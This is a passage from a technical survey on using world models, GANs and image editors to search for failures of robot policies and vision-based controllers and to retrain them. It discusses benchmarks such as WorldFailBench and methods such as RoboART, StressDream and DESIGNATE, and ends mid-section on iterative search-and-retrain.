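No single similarity score seems to be enough. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 scores in a small classifier that refers uncertain cases to a person and learns from the answers. In tests on a public dataset and on photographs of power-grid equipment with artificial fog, rain or snow, its accuracy was 97%. Even without human help, it was 4.6 and 15 percentage points more accurate than two methods that each use one score. Suitable thresholds for these scores vary between datasets,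 so a filter tuned for one runway may need new labelled examples for the next.

Any such filter should run after the search finishes. If the search has to satisfy the filter as it runs, it will tend to find the artifacts that the filter misses.

Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. In Riccio and Tonella's study, pairs of assessors agreed on whether a house-number image was valid only 68% to 76% of the time, depending on the tool. The study separates validity from realism, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog may look fake and still clearly show a dog. An image used to train a controller must show the vehicle where the label puts it, and neither term covers this. Reviewers cannot judge this by eye to within a meter, but they could mark the painted lines in the image. Those lines and the camera's known height and angle would then give a position to compare with the label.

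### Robot failures at the wrong moment

Filters that check single images miss videos in which every frame looks fine but the robot fails in the wrong way. *WorldFailBench* measures this by running the same robot policy from the same starting scene in a world model and in a reference, either a physics simulator or a real robot. In both, the policy chooses its own actions from the images it receives. Experts mark the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong, such as grasping or placing.

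The benchmark compares how often five policies fail at each stage of 20 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. A correlation of 1 would mean that the world model fully reproduces the differences between the policies. Running the simulator a second time gave 0.90, so the measurement is repeatable. The seven world models scored between −0.12 and 0.10. The model that best predicted which policies succeed most often, with a correlation of 0.60, scored only 0.05 on where they fail.

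In a task where the robot has to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulator runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who trusted DreamDojo would collect demonstrations of placing, even though the policy fails mostly at grasping.

The benchmark also tests failure boundaries, where a small change in the scene makes a reliable policy unreliable. The researchers moved, turned or resized one object in steps and looked for neighboring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points over ten runs. They chose 60 such pairs per simulator, then remeasured their success rates with new random seeds to guard against pairs that had differed only by luck. They then ran the policy ten times at each setting in each world model.

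On the two-armed tasks, even the best model for each type of change identified the less reliable setting in 59% to 76% of cases, while repeated simulator runs agreed in at least 95%. The world model understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. For example, when the researchers turned a bottle by a further 20 degrees, one policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 0%. Two world models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. A search for failures in any of these models would therefore be unlikely to select the turned bottle.

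World models can also generate false failures. In a second simulator, three policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 18% to 36% of runs, but DreamDojo's videos showed them failing in at least 98%. Retraining on those videos would focus mostly on a grasp that usually works, and a later drop in the generated failure rate might only mean that the policy had adapted to DreamDojo.

WorldFailBench included no retraining, so its results only suggest how much harm these errors would do. They may also understate the harm, because the benchmark used ordinary runs, whereas a search for failures would favor invented ones.

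Where a physics simulator exists, a direct safeguard is to replay each failure in it several times from the same starting scene and keep only those that recur at the same stage. This would remove most invented failures before training, but it cannot recover real failures that the world model never generated, such as the turned bottle. Only a search in the simulator or on the robot can find those.

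## Using generated failures to choose or weight real data

No filter catches every artifact, and any that slip through go into the training set with a label attached. Some researchers avoid the problem by never training on generated images. They use them only to decide which real data to collect, or how much weight to give the real data they already have. The controller then trains to minimize

Σ wᵢ L(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

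where oᵢ is an image from a real camera, aᵢ is the action that a person or a planning program took there, π is the controller, L measures the error, and wᵢ is the example's weight. The generator can influence the weights and the choice of examples, but not the images or the actions.

Using generated failures only to choose or weight real data limits the damage that an image artifact can do. Training on an image that shows the aircraft 2 m from its labelled position teaches the controller a 2 m error. If the engineer instead records real images from the labelled position, their labels are correct, and the most likely harm is an afternoon spent on images that the controller could already handle. The controller also cannot learn to exploit the generator's errors. By contrast, *PlayWorld* (2026) describes robot policies that did better in a world model but worse in reality after long training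 inside it.

Badly chosen real data can still make a model worse. TaxiNet performed worse overall after training on extra images of the runway intersection, even though all of them were correctly labelled. This risk comes with any targeted choice of training data, with or without a generator.

### Predicting failures from edited images

RoboART, the method presented in *Predictive Red Teaming*, estimates how often a robot policy will succeed in conditions that nobody has yet tried on the robot. An engineer describes each condition in words, such as blue lighting or a person standing near the table. RoboART then works as follows:

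1. Take the first camera images from ordinary episodes that were not used in training, and have an image editor make the described change. The researchers used Imagen 3, a diffusion model, and aimed for 100 edited images per condition.
2. Make four versions of each edit. A vision-language model picks the best one, or discards the image if none shows the change.
3. Run the policy on the edited image and read out its embedding, the vector of numbers in which the policy summarizes what it sees.
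4. Compare this embedding with those of ordinary training images. The anomaly score is the average distance to the k nearest ones.
5. Flag the image if its score is above a threshold. The predicted success rate is the share of images not flagged.

The distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. RoboART sets the threshold so that about 65% of ordinary images pass, because the policy succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. The method rounds up slightly to allow for the small sample, so with 70 ordinary images, for example, the threshold is the 47th lowest score.

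RoboART uses the policy's own embedding to measure how unfamiliar the start of an episode is, and assumes that unfamiliar scenes lead to failure. It does not search latent codes or simulate the control loop. Using the policy's embedding helps because people are poor at predicting which changes will make a robot fail. For example, raising or lowering the table by a few centimeters cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

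The researchers tested two grasping policies in twelve conditions: three colors of light, three colors of table background, four added objects, a person near the table, and a changed table height. They ran each policy at least 20 times per condition on the real robot, for a total of more than 500 trials. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 for the first policy and 0.19 for the second. The predicted order of the conditions, from worst to best, correlated with the real order at 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second.

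With 20 trials, a measured success rate differs from the true rate by an average of at most about 0.09 through chance alone. The predictions for the first policy were therefore about as accurate as this test could show, while the error for the second was roughly twice what chance would explain.

The results also depend on settings that are hard to choose without real trials. Across different values of k and different numbers of ordinary comparison images, the average error ranged from 0.10 to 0.23 for the first policy and from 0.19 to 0.25 for the second. The main reported errors, 0.10 and 0.19, are the lowest in these ranges.

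Unrealistic edits do not seem to be the main source of error. The researchers ran the same detector on real images from the twelve conditions, with average errors of 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited images. This comparison is rough because they had only about 20 real images per condition. Still, a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene or fail in a familiar one, and better image editing would not fix that.

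### Collecting data where the policy should do worst

RoboART predicted the lowest success for the first policy under blue light, on a blue background and at the changed table height. The researchers collected about 100 real demonstrations in each condition, which took around an hour each time. They then fine-tuned the policy on the 80/20 mix of old and new data. The new demonstrations made up about 9% of the combined data, so this mix gave each one more than twice the weight it would otherwise have had.

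Success rates rose to between two and seven times their earlier level in the three conditions, and to between two and five times in the other colors of light and background, for which there were no new data. Such multiples are easiest to reach from a low start, since a success rate of 50% can at most double.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned policy only with the policy before fine-tuning. They did not try adding 300 untargeted demonstrations instead, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of RoboART's choice from the benefit of more data. The policy also improved in other colors, which suggests that the exact choice may have mattered little. All the original demonstrations had the same lighting and pink background, so new ones in almost any color might have taught the policy to pay less attention to color.

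Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, ran a comparison of this kind at an equal budget. They divided a fixed number of new demonstrations among factors such as lighting, camera position and table height. One strategy gave the whole budget to the factor with the lowest success rate, which is close to what RoboART's users would do, except that Zha and colleagues measured the success rates instead of predicting them. These are the average success rates on five simulated tasks after retraining:

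| How the new demonstrations were divided | 20 new | 100 new |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among all factors | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| All to the factor with the lowest success | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| All to the factors with the largest predicted gain | 54.9% | 66.9% |

Targeting the worst factor was about three points better than spreading the budget equally, but the result varied greatly between tasks. With 100 new demonstrations, targeting was 26.5 points better on one version of a tool-use task and 16 points worse on another. On real robots, raising the budget from 20 to 100 demonstrations improved the policy little with either of the first two strategies, and sometimes made it worse.

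The third strategy estimates how much more data would help. Zha and colleagues retrain the policy several times with different amounts of the existing data for each pair of factors, fit a curve to the success rates, and extend it to the planned amount of data. If a factor has a low success rate but a nearly flat curve, more demonstrations of it would help little. This method requires a lot of training and testing. Even a simplified version needed 12 trained policies for five factors.

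The study also tested a less demanding version that replaces measured success with a similarity between embeddings, much like RoboART's anomaly score. On three simulated tasks, this version averaged 63.2% with 20 new demonstrations and 66.9% with 100, compared with 61.3% and 68.6% for the full method. It still needs a real first image from each target condition. Edited images might replace these, which would let an engineer choose what to collect before setting up any of the conditions, but the study did not test this.

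The worst predicted cases can also be less useful than observed failures. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, which used no image generator, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a robot policy on a sample of real setups and fitted a statistical model to the results. They then collected new demonstrations either at the observed failures or at an equal number of setups for which the model confidently predicted a poor result.

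One task was to set a cup upright, scored from 0 to 3. Before retraining, the policy averaged 0.23 on the predicted failures and 0.50 on the observed ones, so the predicted failures were harder. But retraining on the observed failures raised the average score over all setups by 0.61, compared with 0.45 for the predicted ones. The new demonstrations helped about equally at the chosen setups, so the difference came from how much they helped at other setups. Retraining on observed failures also worked better on a second task. Under both strategies, the policy got worse at some setups even though it had more training data.

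### Searching a video model's starting noise

RoboART shows only which conditions look unfamiliar, whereas the videos in StressDream, the noise search by Seo and colleagues, show what the robot would do in them. The same actions can turn out well or badly. If a robot lifts an open bag of coffee beans high above a container, the beans may or may not spill. An ordinary video from the world model shows only one outcome, usually the good one, so StressDream searches for starting noise that produces a bad one.

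The vision-language model that scores each video answers a question such as whether coffee beans have spilled. The search raises

log p(yes) − log p(no)

or the reverse, if "no" would mean failure. Computing the exact gradient through 50 denoising steps needs too much memory for the driving model. Seo and colleagues therefore take the gradient at the finished video and apply it directly to the noise, scaled by a constant. On the smaller model for robot arms, they could compute both versions. The approximate gradient raised the score and the exact one did not, possibly because of rounding errors over so many steps.

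Three penalty terms keep the noise ε, a vector of D numbers, typical.

The norm term, (‖ε‖ − √D)², keeps the vector's length near √D. This is not enough on its own, because a vector of all ones also has length √D but looks nothing like noise.

The isotropy term detects that case. It shuffles the numbers, cuts them into short blocks, and, for each pair of positions in a block, averages the product of the two numbers across all blocks. For true noise, the average is close to 1 when a position is paired with itself and close to 0 otherwise. For the vector of ones, it is 1 for every pair.

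Shuffling destroys any spatial pattern, so the isotropy term cannot detect noise whose values are right but rise smoothly from one side of the image to the other. The flat-spectrum term detects such noise by using a Fourier transform to split it into coarse and fine patterns and penalizing differences in strength between them, since true noise contains all of them about equally.

Seo and colleagues tested the terms in their toy car world. The car drives at 1 m/s, fails if it enters a circle with a radius of 25 cm, and at every step has a 20% chance of steering the opposite way from its command. For each of 5,000 random combinations of a start and a series of commands, they simulated 10,000 runs to check whether the car could fail. With all three terms, StressDream found most of the possible failures and rarely generated impossible ones, which were common without the terms.

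They also measured how far the generated images lay from the training images, with higher scores meaning farther away:

| Penalty terms used | Score |
|---|---|
| No search, ordinary generation | 167.1 |
| All three | 171.7 |
| All but the flat-spectrum term | 172.2 |
| All but the isotropy term | 187.3 |
| All but the norm term | 206.1 |
| None | 696.6 |

The norm term mattered most. The flat-spectrum term made almost no difference, but it may matter more in large video models, whose noise can contain far more spatial patterns than the toy model's 1,024 numbers.

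For the robot arm, the researchers recorded 100 real failures across six tasks, including stacking blocks, pouring coffee beans and moving open bags. They gave the world model the first images and the recorded actions, and people judged whether the generated videos showed a failure. StressDream detected 94% of the failures, compared with 54% for random generation.

The false alarm rate is harder to determine. StressDream also generated failures for some recordings in which the robot had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that some of these successes were lucky, which is plausible when the robot is handling an open bag of coffee beans. Running the same actions on the robot several times could test this, since a single recording shows only one outcome.

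### Weighting demonstrations by how easily they fail

This uncertainty matters because the retraining experiment applies StressDream to successful recordings. Seo and colleagues collected 40 successful real demonstrations for each of the six tasks and, for each demonstration, searched for a generated video in which its actions failed. A demonstration kept a weight of 1.0 if its actions still succeeded in the generated video and got a weight of 0.1 if they failed. They then fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on the weighted demonstrations, applying the weights both to the loss and to how often training drew each demonstration. If the two effects multiply, a demonstration weighted 0.1 counted a hundredth as much as one weighted 1.0.

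Reweighting the demonstrations raised the average success rate over 20 real trials per task to 71%, from 39% for a copy of π0.5 fine-tuned on the same demonstrations with equal weights. This is a much better control than the one in the RoboART experiment because both policies had the same real data. With 120 trials per policy, the 32-point gap is far too large to be explained by chance variation in the trials.

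The experiment does not show how much of the gain required the search. Weights based on ordinary generated videos, or on a person's judgment of which demonstrations looked careless, might have produced some of the same gain. Reducing the weight of randomly chosen demonstrations would probably not have helped, since it amounts to training on fewer examples. The flags must therefore have carried some information about which actions were risky.

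They do not have to be very accurate to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 of 40 demonstrations are careful and 15 are risky, and that a flagged demonstration counts for a tenth as much as an unflagged one:

| Flags | Careful demonstrations' share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| None, equal weights | 62.5% |
| All 15 risky ones flagged | 94% |
| 10 risky ones flagged, and 10 careful ones by mistake | 73% |

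Even with half the flags wrong, the policy learns from a better mixture than before. If the flags were unrelated to risk, the mixture would stay about the same on average, and the policy would just have less data to learn from. The weights do more harm when the generator's errors follow a pattern. If the world model draws dark bags badly and always shows them spilling, the policy learns very little from demonstrations with dark bags and may then fail when it handles such bags.

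Weighting cannot add a behavior that is missing from the demonstrations. If all 40 demonstrations of a task are risky, they get the same weight, and the policy learns the same risky motion as before. Fixing this requires new demonstrations.

### Failures the generator cannot show

Neither method can respond to a failure that its generator does not produce. RoboART's image editor can turn the light blue, but it does not move the shadows. This would be a serious gap for TaxiNet, because the aircraft's own shadow was the suspected cause of TaxiNet's trouble on clear afternoons. The editor also changes each camera's image separately, so an added object can have different shapes in the overhead and wrist views. It cannot show changes that are invisible in the image, such as a heavier object. RoboART also tests only the conditions on the engineer's list.

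A world model's training data limits what it can generate. Seo and colleagues used two versions of a driving world model to search for collisions, and only one had trained on recordings of collisions. The version that had not trained on them could not produce a collision even with the search. In one scene where the cars should have hit each other, the second car vanished.

The researchers take this as a sign that StressDream does not invent implausible events. That fits some of their other tests, in which the search did not make beans spill from a closed bag. But collisions do happen, and a search that cannot find them because the model was trained without collision data will give dangerous driving a good score.

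Many released world models for robots may have this problem. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions of successful demonstrations, for example by making the robot let go too early, and ran the altered actions in a simulator or on a real arm to see which failed. They tested a version of Ctrl-World, the model StressDream uses for robot arms, that had been adapted to simulated tasks. For 27 of 30 failing action sequences, its predicted outcome looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure.

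Training on verified failures helps models predict failure. On one set of simulated tasks, a second model, Cosmos Policy, predicted success for about 80% of failing actions. After Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on altered actions with known outcomes, four separately trained copies predicted success for 30% to 43% of failing actions. On a real arm, the share of failures for which a world model predicted a success-like outcome fell from 90% to 33%. However, in the main simulated comparison, the share of successful actions wrongly predicted to fail rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of longer tasks, the fine-tuned model still could not distinguish success from failure.

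If the world model misses a failure, the harm is limited because the risky demonstration keeps the full weight it would have had anyway. False alarms reduce the weight of good demonstrations, so a world model that predicts failure too often could be worse for weighting than one that predicts it too rarely.

### The cost of real data

StressDream's retraining used 240 real demonstrations, but Seo and colleagues first fine-tuned the world model on 1,040 remote-controlled recordings of successes and failures, 100 to 250 per task. They did not test whether the successful recordings would have helped more as training data for the policy. A world model already trained on these tasks would not need most of the recordings, and the same model can be used to test many policies.

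A 20-step search on the driving model takes about 30 minutes on an H100, a high-end GPU, so checking 240 recordings this way would take 120 GPU-hours. The robot-arm model produces smaller images and needs only 10 steps per search.

RoboART's 300 demonstrations took about three hours to record, plus the time to change the lights, the background and the table. That is quick for a robot arm, partly because a motion-planning program produced the original demonstrations without a person guiding the arm. Targeting saves more time when a person has to control the robot. Ankile and colleagues point out that an operator who records evenly across all starting positions spends most of the time on positions where the policy already works.

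Collecting data on request is much harder outdoors. An engineer can put a blue mat on a table in a minute, but has to wait for fog at dusk and cannot safely stage a near-collision in a car to record the right response. In such cases, the generator may correctly identify the data the controller needs long before anyone can record them.

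## How repaired controllers do on real held-out conditions

Engineers can retrain a controller on generated images of fog, but only a test in real fog shows whether the controller has improved. Such tests are rare. More often, researchers retrain image classifiers and similar networks on generated images and test them on real photographs. This evidence is indirect because these networks do not steer anything. However, some of these studies compare images found by a search with images decoded from random latent codes, a comparison missing from Agarwal and Chinchali's night test.

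### Meanings of "held out"

In the strict sense, a condition is held out if neither the controller nor the generator has trained on images of it. Researchers often use the term more loosely. For a test on a runway at night, it could mean any of these:

| What training lacked | Controller trained on | Generator trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test images themselves | Other night images of this runway | Other night images of this runway |
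| Night images with labels | Day images | Unlabelled night images of this runway |
| Night images of this runway | Day images | Night images of another runway |
| All night images (strict sense) | Day images | Day images, perhaps with some at dusk |

How strict a test should be depends on what the repair is for. A company with hours of unlabelled night footage can let its generator train on that footage. For a condition that nobody has filmed, only a strict test is informative. Such a test is hard to pass because the generator has to extrapolate, for example from dusk to night, or combine rain and darkness after seeing each only separately.

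### Classifiers in new light

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, trained classifiers with what they call a model of natural variation, a generator G(x, δ) that takes a photograph x and a latent code δ and redraws the scene in different light or weather. The generator learns from two sets of unlabelled photographs, such as street signs in sun and in snow, and doesn't need matching pairs. As in Stutz and colleagues' method, the aim is to minimize the classifier's loss on the hardest version of each training photograph, with the original label. In practice, they also train on the original photographs.

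Two of the collections the researchers used, one of house numbers and one of German traffic signs, contain real variation in light. They sorted the photographs by brightness and by contrast and left out the middle of each range. They trained classifiers on labelled dark photographs and tested them on bright ones, and did the same for low and high contrast. The bright condition was not fully held out, because the generator had trained on unlabelled bright photographs from the same collection, though not on the test photographs.

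They chose the latent codes in three ways: at random, by taking the hardest of ten random draws, and by a ten-step gradient search. These are the accuracies on the test photographs:

| Test photographs | No generated images | Random codes | Hardest of ten draws | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright house numbers | 30.5% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| High-contrast house numbers | 55.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
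| Bright traffic signs | 40.3% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| High-contrast traffic signs | 44.5% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |

Random codes raised the average accuracy from 42.8% to 65.3%, while gradient search raised it only to 56.8%. Gradient search did much better than random codes on bright traffic signs but worse on everything else. On high-contrast house numbers, it did no better than using no generated images.

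The near tie between random codes and the hardest of ten draws is weak evidence about whether searching helps. The algorithm draws ten batches of 64 codes, one code per image, and keeps the batch with the highest total loss. These totals differ little between batches, so the hardest of ten is only slightly harder than a typical one. The gradient search, by contrast, adjusts each image's code separately.

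In another experiment on bright house numbers, lengthening the gradient search from one step to ten lowered the classifier's accuracy from 81.9% to 75.7%. Robey and colleagues suggest that more steps find harder variation. The experiment can't rule out that the extra steps also led the search to generator artifacts. All three methods scored at least 11 points higher here than in the table above. The paper describes the change in brightness the same way for both experiments and does not explain the difference. In both, a ten-step gradient search still did worse than random codes.

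Accuracy also rose with the quality of the generator. The researchers saved copies of one generator at eight points in its training, from 10 to 4,000 steps, and trained classifiers with each copy. With the earliest copy, which produced noise, the classifier did about as well on high-contrast house numbers as one trained without generated images.

### Stricter tests on classifiers

Robey and colleagues also ran tests that come closer to the strict sense of held-out. In one, the generator trained on images of street signs in clear conditions and in mild bad weather, level 2 on a scale of 5. The classifier trained only on labelled clear images and on images the generator made from them. At level 5, the classifier was 8 to 17 percentage points more accurate than the better of two baselines in snow, haze, rain and loss of color, even though both baselines had trained on labelled images at level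 2.

An engineer with footage of light fog would need this kind of extrapolation. But the weather in these images is artificial, and the same image-processing steps presumably produced both the light and the heavy snow. Real heavy snow also covers signs, sticks to the lens and changes how drivers behave, and a generator could not learn any of this from light snow.

The strictest test on real photographs used combinations of brightness and contrast changes that were absent from the photographs used to train the generators and the classifier. The researchers trained one generator to change brightness and another to change contrast, then applied one after the other. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.2% on house numbers that were both brighter and higher in contrast than the training images, and from 13.6% to 49.9% on those that were brighter but lower in contrast. The codes were random, so these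 gains did not come from a search for failures.

A generator can also learn a condition from one set of images and apply it to another. One generator learned how to darken images using photographs of German traffic signs, and the researchers then used it to train a classifier for a different set of signs. Accuracy on dark images from the second set rose from 47.6% to 72.4% with random codes and to 67.8% with gradient search. The equivalent for TaxiNet would be a generator that learns what night looks like at one airport and is used to retrain a controller for another, although small shifts in the image would matter more for TaxiNet than for sign classification.

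### What searching adds under real lighting

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, used one of the few datasets that show the same scenes under many real lights. It has about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 different lightings. They trained a conditional VAE, which takes a photograph and a latent code and redraws the scene in another light. They then compared random codes with codes found by search, on the task of labeling each pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper.

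The test used 30 scenes that neither the network nor the generator had trained on. The lightings themselves were not held out, since the same 25 variations appear in the training scenes. The last column gives accuracy on the most damaging images that a search could find with the generator:

| Training images | Real photographs of new scenes | Generator's worst images |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2% | 14.9% |
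| Generated lighting, random codes | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Generated lighting, searched codes | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Real photographs in varied lighting | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Training on generated lighting improved the network in the real world, but searching for codes instead of choosing them at random added only 0.2 points on real photographs, compared with 10.7 points on the generator's images. The network trained on real photographs was the best on real scenes but a distant second on the generator's images, so someone who tested only on the generator would have picked the wrong network.

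Generated images brought only about half the gain of real ones, even though the generator could match photographs of the test scenes with an average squared error of only 0.006. Poor coverage therefore does not seem to explain the gap. The reason may be that the generator's typical images differ from typical photographs.

This comparison may hide a benefit from searching, which is meant to help with the hardest conditions, because the 41.7% is an average over all the lightings. Searching could have helped a lot in one or two difficult lightings and done slight harm in the rest. A breakdown by lighting could show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the average.

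The same pattern appears in a second experiment by Wong and Kolter, on small photographs with artificial corruptions such as fog and blur. They kept three types of corruption out of both the generator's and the classifier's training. On these, accuracy was 89.6% after training with random codes, 89.9% with searched codes, and 68.1% with ordinary training. On the generator's worst images at a moderate distance from the original, accuracy was 55.6% with searched codes and 43.4% with random codes. The held-out corruptions resemble some of those used in training, as Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur, so this was not a demanding test of extrapolation.

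### A search that helped on real street photographs

The best evidence that a failure search can improve performance on real images comes from a method that searches a simulator instead of latent codes. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, present DESIGNATE, which works as follows:

1. A genetic algorithm picks a position and heading for a car in a driving simulator.
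2. The simulator outputs a map that marks each pixel as road, car, building and so on.
3. A GAN turns this map into an image that looks like a photograph of a European street.
4. The network under test labels the pixels of that image, and the map supplies the correct answer.
5. The algorithm favors positions where the network misses cars and where the image differs from those already found.

The network does segmentation, which means it labels pixels, and is not a controller. It and the GAN had trained on the same 2,975 photographs from Cityscapes, a dataset of streets in 50 European cities. The test used 500 Cityscapes photographs that neither had trained on, but it didn't include any new conditions.

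The researchers retrained the network ten times with each method, adding at most 900 images each time. The score is the area that both the network and the correct map mark as car, divided by the area that either marks as car, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Retraining | Median score | A quarter of photographs score below | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Longer training on the original photographs | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
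| Random positions, images from the GAN | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Search, plain simulator images | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Search without the reward for variety, images from the GAN | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Of the eight-point gain in the median, longer training accounts for two points, random generated images add one, and choosing the images by search adds the remaining five. DESIGNATE found only 721 images on average, so its advantage over the random method did not come from adding more data. Without the reward for variety, however, the search was only a point better than random images. In Ankile and colleagues' robot experiments, too, much of the benefit came from spreading new data widely.

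Attaoui and colleagues give the original network's average score as 0.80 in one place and 0.71 in another, so the ranking of the methods is more certain than the size of the gain.

DESIGNATE has two advantages over a typical latent search. Its labels come from a simulator, so the search cannot turn a car into a wall by altering a latent code. DESIGNATE also discards an image if the network did much better on the simulator's version of the scene, which usually means the GAN failed to draw a car where the map has one. Even so, the network missed every car pixel in at least a quarter of the images the search kept. Some of those cars may have been missing from the images, but too many wrong labels would probably have made the network worse on real streets.

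The same experiment included TACTIC, an earlier tool that does a true latent search. It uses a GAN to change the weather in a photograph and searches the GAN's latent code for versions that the network gets wrong. Retraining on TACTIC's images gave a median of 0.84, the same as longer training, even though TACTIC had the advantage of making its images from 220 of the 500 test photographs. But Cityscapes shows mostly daytime streets in fair weather, while TACTIC produces night, rain and snow. The test could not have shown an improvement in conditions missing from the test photographs.

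These four comparisons disagree on whether searching helps. Gradient search did worse than random codes on most of the house numbers and signs, made no difference under real lighting, and did no better than longer training in TACTIC's case. DESIGNATE's search clearly helped. The obvious difference is that DESIGNATE searched for new scenes with known labels, while the others altered the appearance of existing photographs. DESIGNATE also looked for many different failures instead of the worst version of each image. No study has varied these two features separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

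### Real robots after retraining

Tests on robots show whether retraining improves actual behavior. *XPACE* (2026), from the robotics arm of the carmaker XPENG, describes one of the clearest gains from generated video. The company's humanoid robot learned from human and robot demonstrations, and a world model then generated examples of how to recover from small errors:

1. Choose a moment in a successful demonstration and the arm that moves more.
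2. Plan a motion that takes this arm off course for 8 or 16 steps and then brings it back.
3. Have the world model generate what the robot's camera would record during this motion.
4. Discard the clip unless its last image closely resembles the original moment.
5. Attach the rest of the real demonstration, and train only on the part that starts where the arm is farthest off course.

The last step matters because the robot should learn the way back and not the mistake. These clips made up 8% of the training mixture, and the rest was the same data as before. Each policy then had 20 trials per task on the real robot:

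| Task | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a basket | 16 | 18 |
| Pour water from a bottle | 10 | 19 |
| Hand a can of cola to a person | 11 | 15 |

The overall success rate rose from 62% to 87%, too large a change to attribute to luck in 60 trials, though the gain on the banana task alone could easily be luck. The retrained policy also trained for longer, and *XPACE* doesn't compare it with a policy trained equally long without the generated clips, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

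The researchers set the size of the errors in advance instead of searching for errors that make the robot fail, so the experiment is not evidence for failure search. They also held out no conditions. Before this retraining, they had tested the policy on two harder tasks: stacking bowls, which was missing from the robot demonstrations, and picking up a block among unfamiliar objects. They don't report results on either task for the retrained policy, so it's unknown whether learning to recover also helps in unfamiliar scenes.

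Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for failures among object shapes instead of images. Their method bends a 3D model of an object by moving a few points on its surface, runs the robot policy on it in a physics simulator, and keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates. They applied it to a policy that inserts a plug into a socket. For each of two shapes the method found, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the policy on that shape and the original plug. They then printed the shapes in plastic and ran 40 trials with each on a real arm.

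| Plug | Original policy | Fine-tuned on this shape |
|---|---|---|
| Shape 1, in simulation | 25.0% | 87.8% |
| Shape 1, real arm | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Shape 2, in simulation | 45.0% | 93.8% |
| Shape 2, real arm | 55.0% | 82.5% |

The failures and their repair carried over to the real arm without training on it, which is strong evidence that the shapes exposed real weaknesses rather than quirks of the simulator. Success with the original plug was 90% before fine-tuning and 85% and 95% afterward, differences too small to distinguish from chance in 40 trials.

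This result is weaker evidence about held-out conditions, because each policy was tested on the same bad shape it had trained on. Goel and colleagues did not test the policy trained on shape 1 with a plug of shape 2, although the printed plugs were already available. They also did not train a policy on randomly bent plugs. Random bending may well have produced useful shapes, since in a separate grasping test the worst random shapes lowered success by 65%, compared with 76% for the full search. The insertion policy receives positions instead of camera images, so the result cannot show whether a repair made with generated images would carry over as well.

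In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) used a world model to place recorded robot failures in new scenes. They retrained a failure detector, not the robot's policy. They added 75 generated clips to 66 real recordings and tested on 74 recordings from a separate session. The detector found 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for the best version trained on real recordings alone, and its false alarms fell from 5 of 41 successful runs to none. They did not compare it with a version trained on other generated clips or more real recordings, so the gain may simply reflect more data. A good detector can still make a robot safer without changing its policy, as when a detector slowed TaxiNet on dangerous images.

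Other real-robot experiments also left out part of the process. Chen and colleagues did not search for failures, and the policies in the RoboART and StressDream experiments were trained only on real images.

### The missing test on a vehicle

A full test of a latent-space repair would search a generator's latent codes for closed-loop failures, retrain an image-based controller on images from those failures, and drive a real vehicle in a held-out condition. None of the studies discussed so far does all of this. Ma and colleagues come closest. Their model racing car followed a real lane after training on a GAN's images, but their method does not collect latent-space failure cases. The comma.ai policies drove real cars after training on generated images of ordinary driving, with no search for failures. Agarwal and Chinchali did search latent codes, but worked only in simulation.

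Testing repaired controllers on real held-out conditions is difficult partly because it takes many runs. With 20 trials per controller, researchers can reliably detect only a very large change, such as a rise in the success rate from 50% to 90%. Vehicles ready for real roads or runways fail much less often than that. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 5% would take about 430 runs per controller. Pairing the runs, so that both controllers face the same starting positions and light, can reduce this number.

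The test would also need a third controller, retrained on images from random codes, to isolate the effect of the search. The difference between the two retrained controllers may be small, in which case detecting it would take even more runs. A model car on an indoor track is probably the most practical place to start, because the researchers can set up lighting that neither the controller nor the generator has seen before.

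## Whether repeated search and retraining comes to an end

One round of retraining rarely removes every failure, and the retrained controller may fail on latent codes that the old one handled. The obvious response is to repeat this search-and-retrain cycle, adding the new failures to the training data each time, until a search finds none. That may happen after a few cycles or never, and even then the controller may still have failures that the search missed.

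### Safety for every latent code

Let S(θ, z) measure how safely a controller with weights θ drives when the generator uses latent code z. For TaxiNet, it could be 1.5 m minus the aircraft's greatest distance from the centerline during the run, so a negative value means a closed-loop failure. The engineer wants to

minimize ℓ(θ) subject to S(θ, z) ≥ 0 for every z in Z

where ℓ is the ordinary training loss and Z is the set of allowed codes. This is a robust optimization problem, which means that the constraint has to hold for every value of something the engineer does not control. Z contains infinitely many codes, so no training procedure can check them one by one. Repeated search and retraining works with a short list instead:

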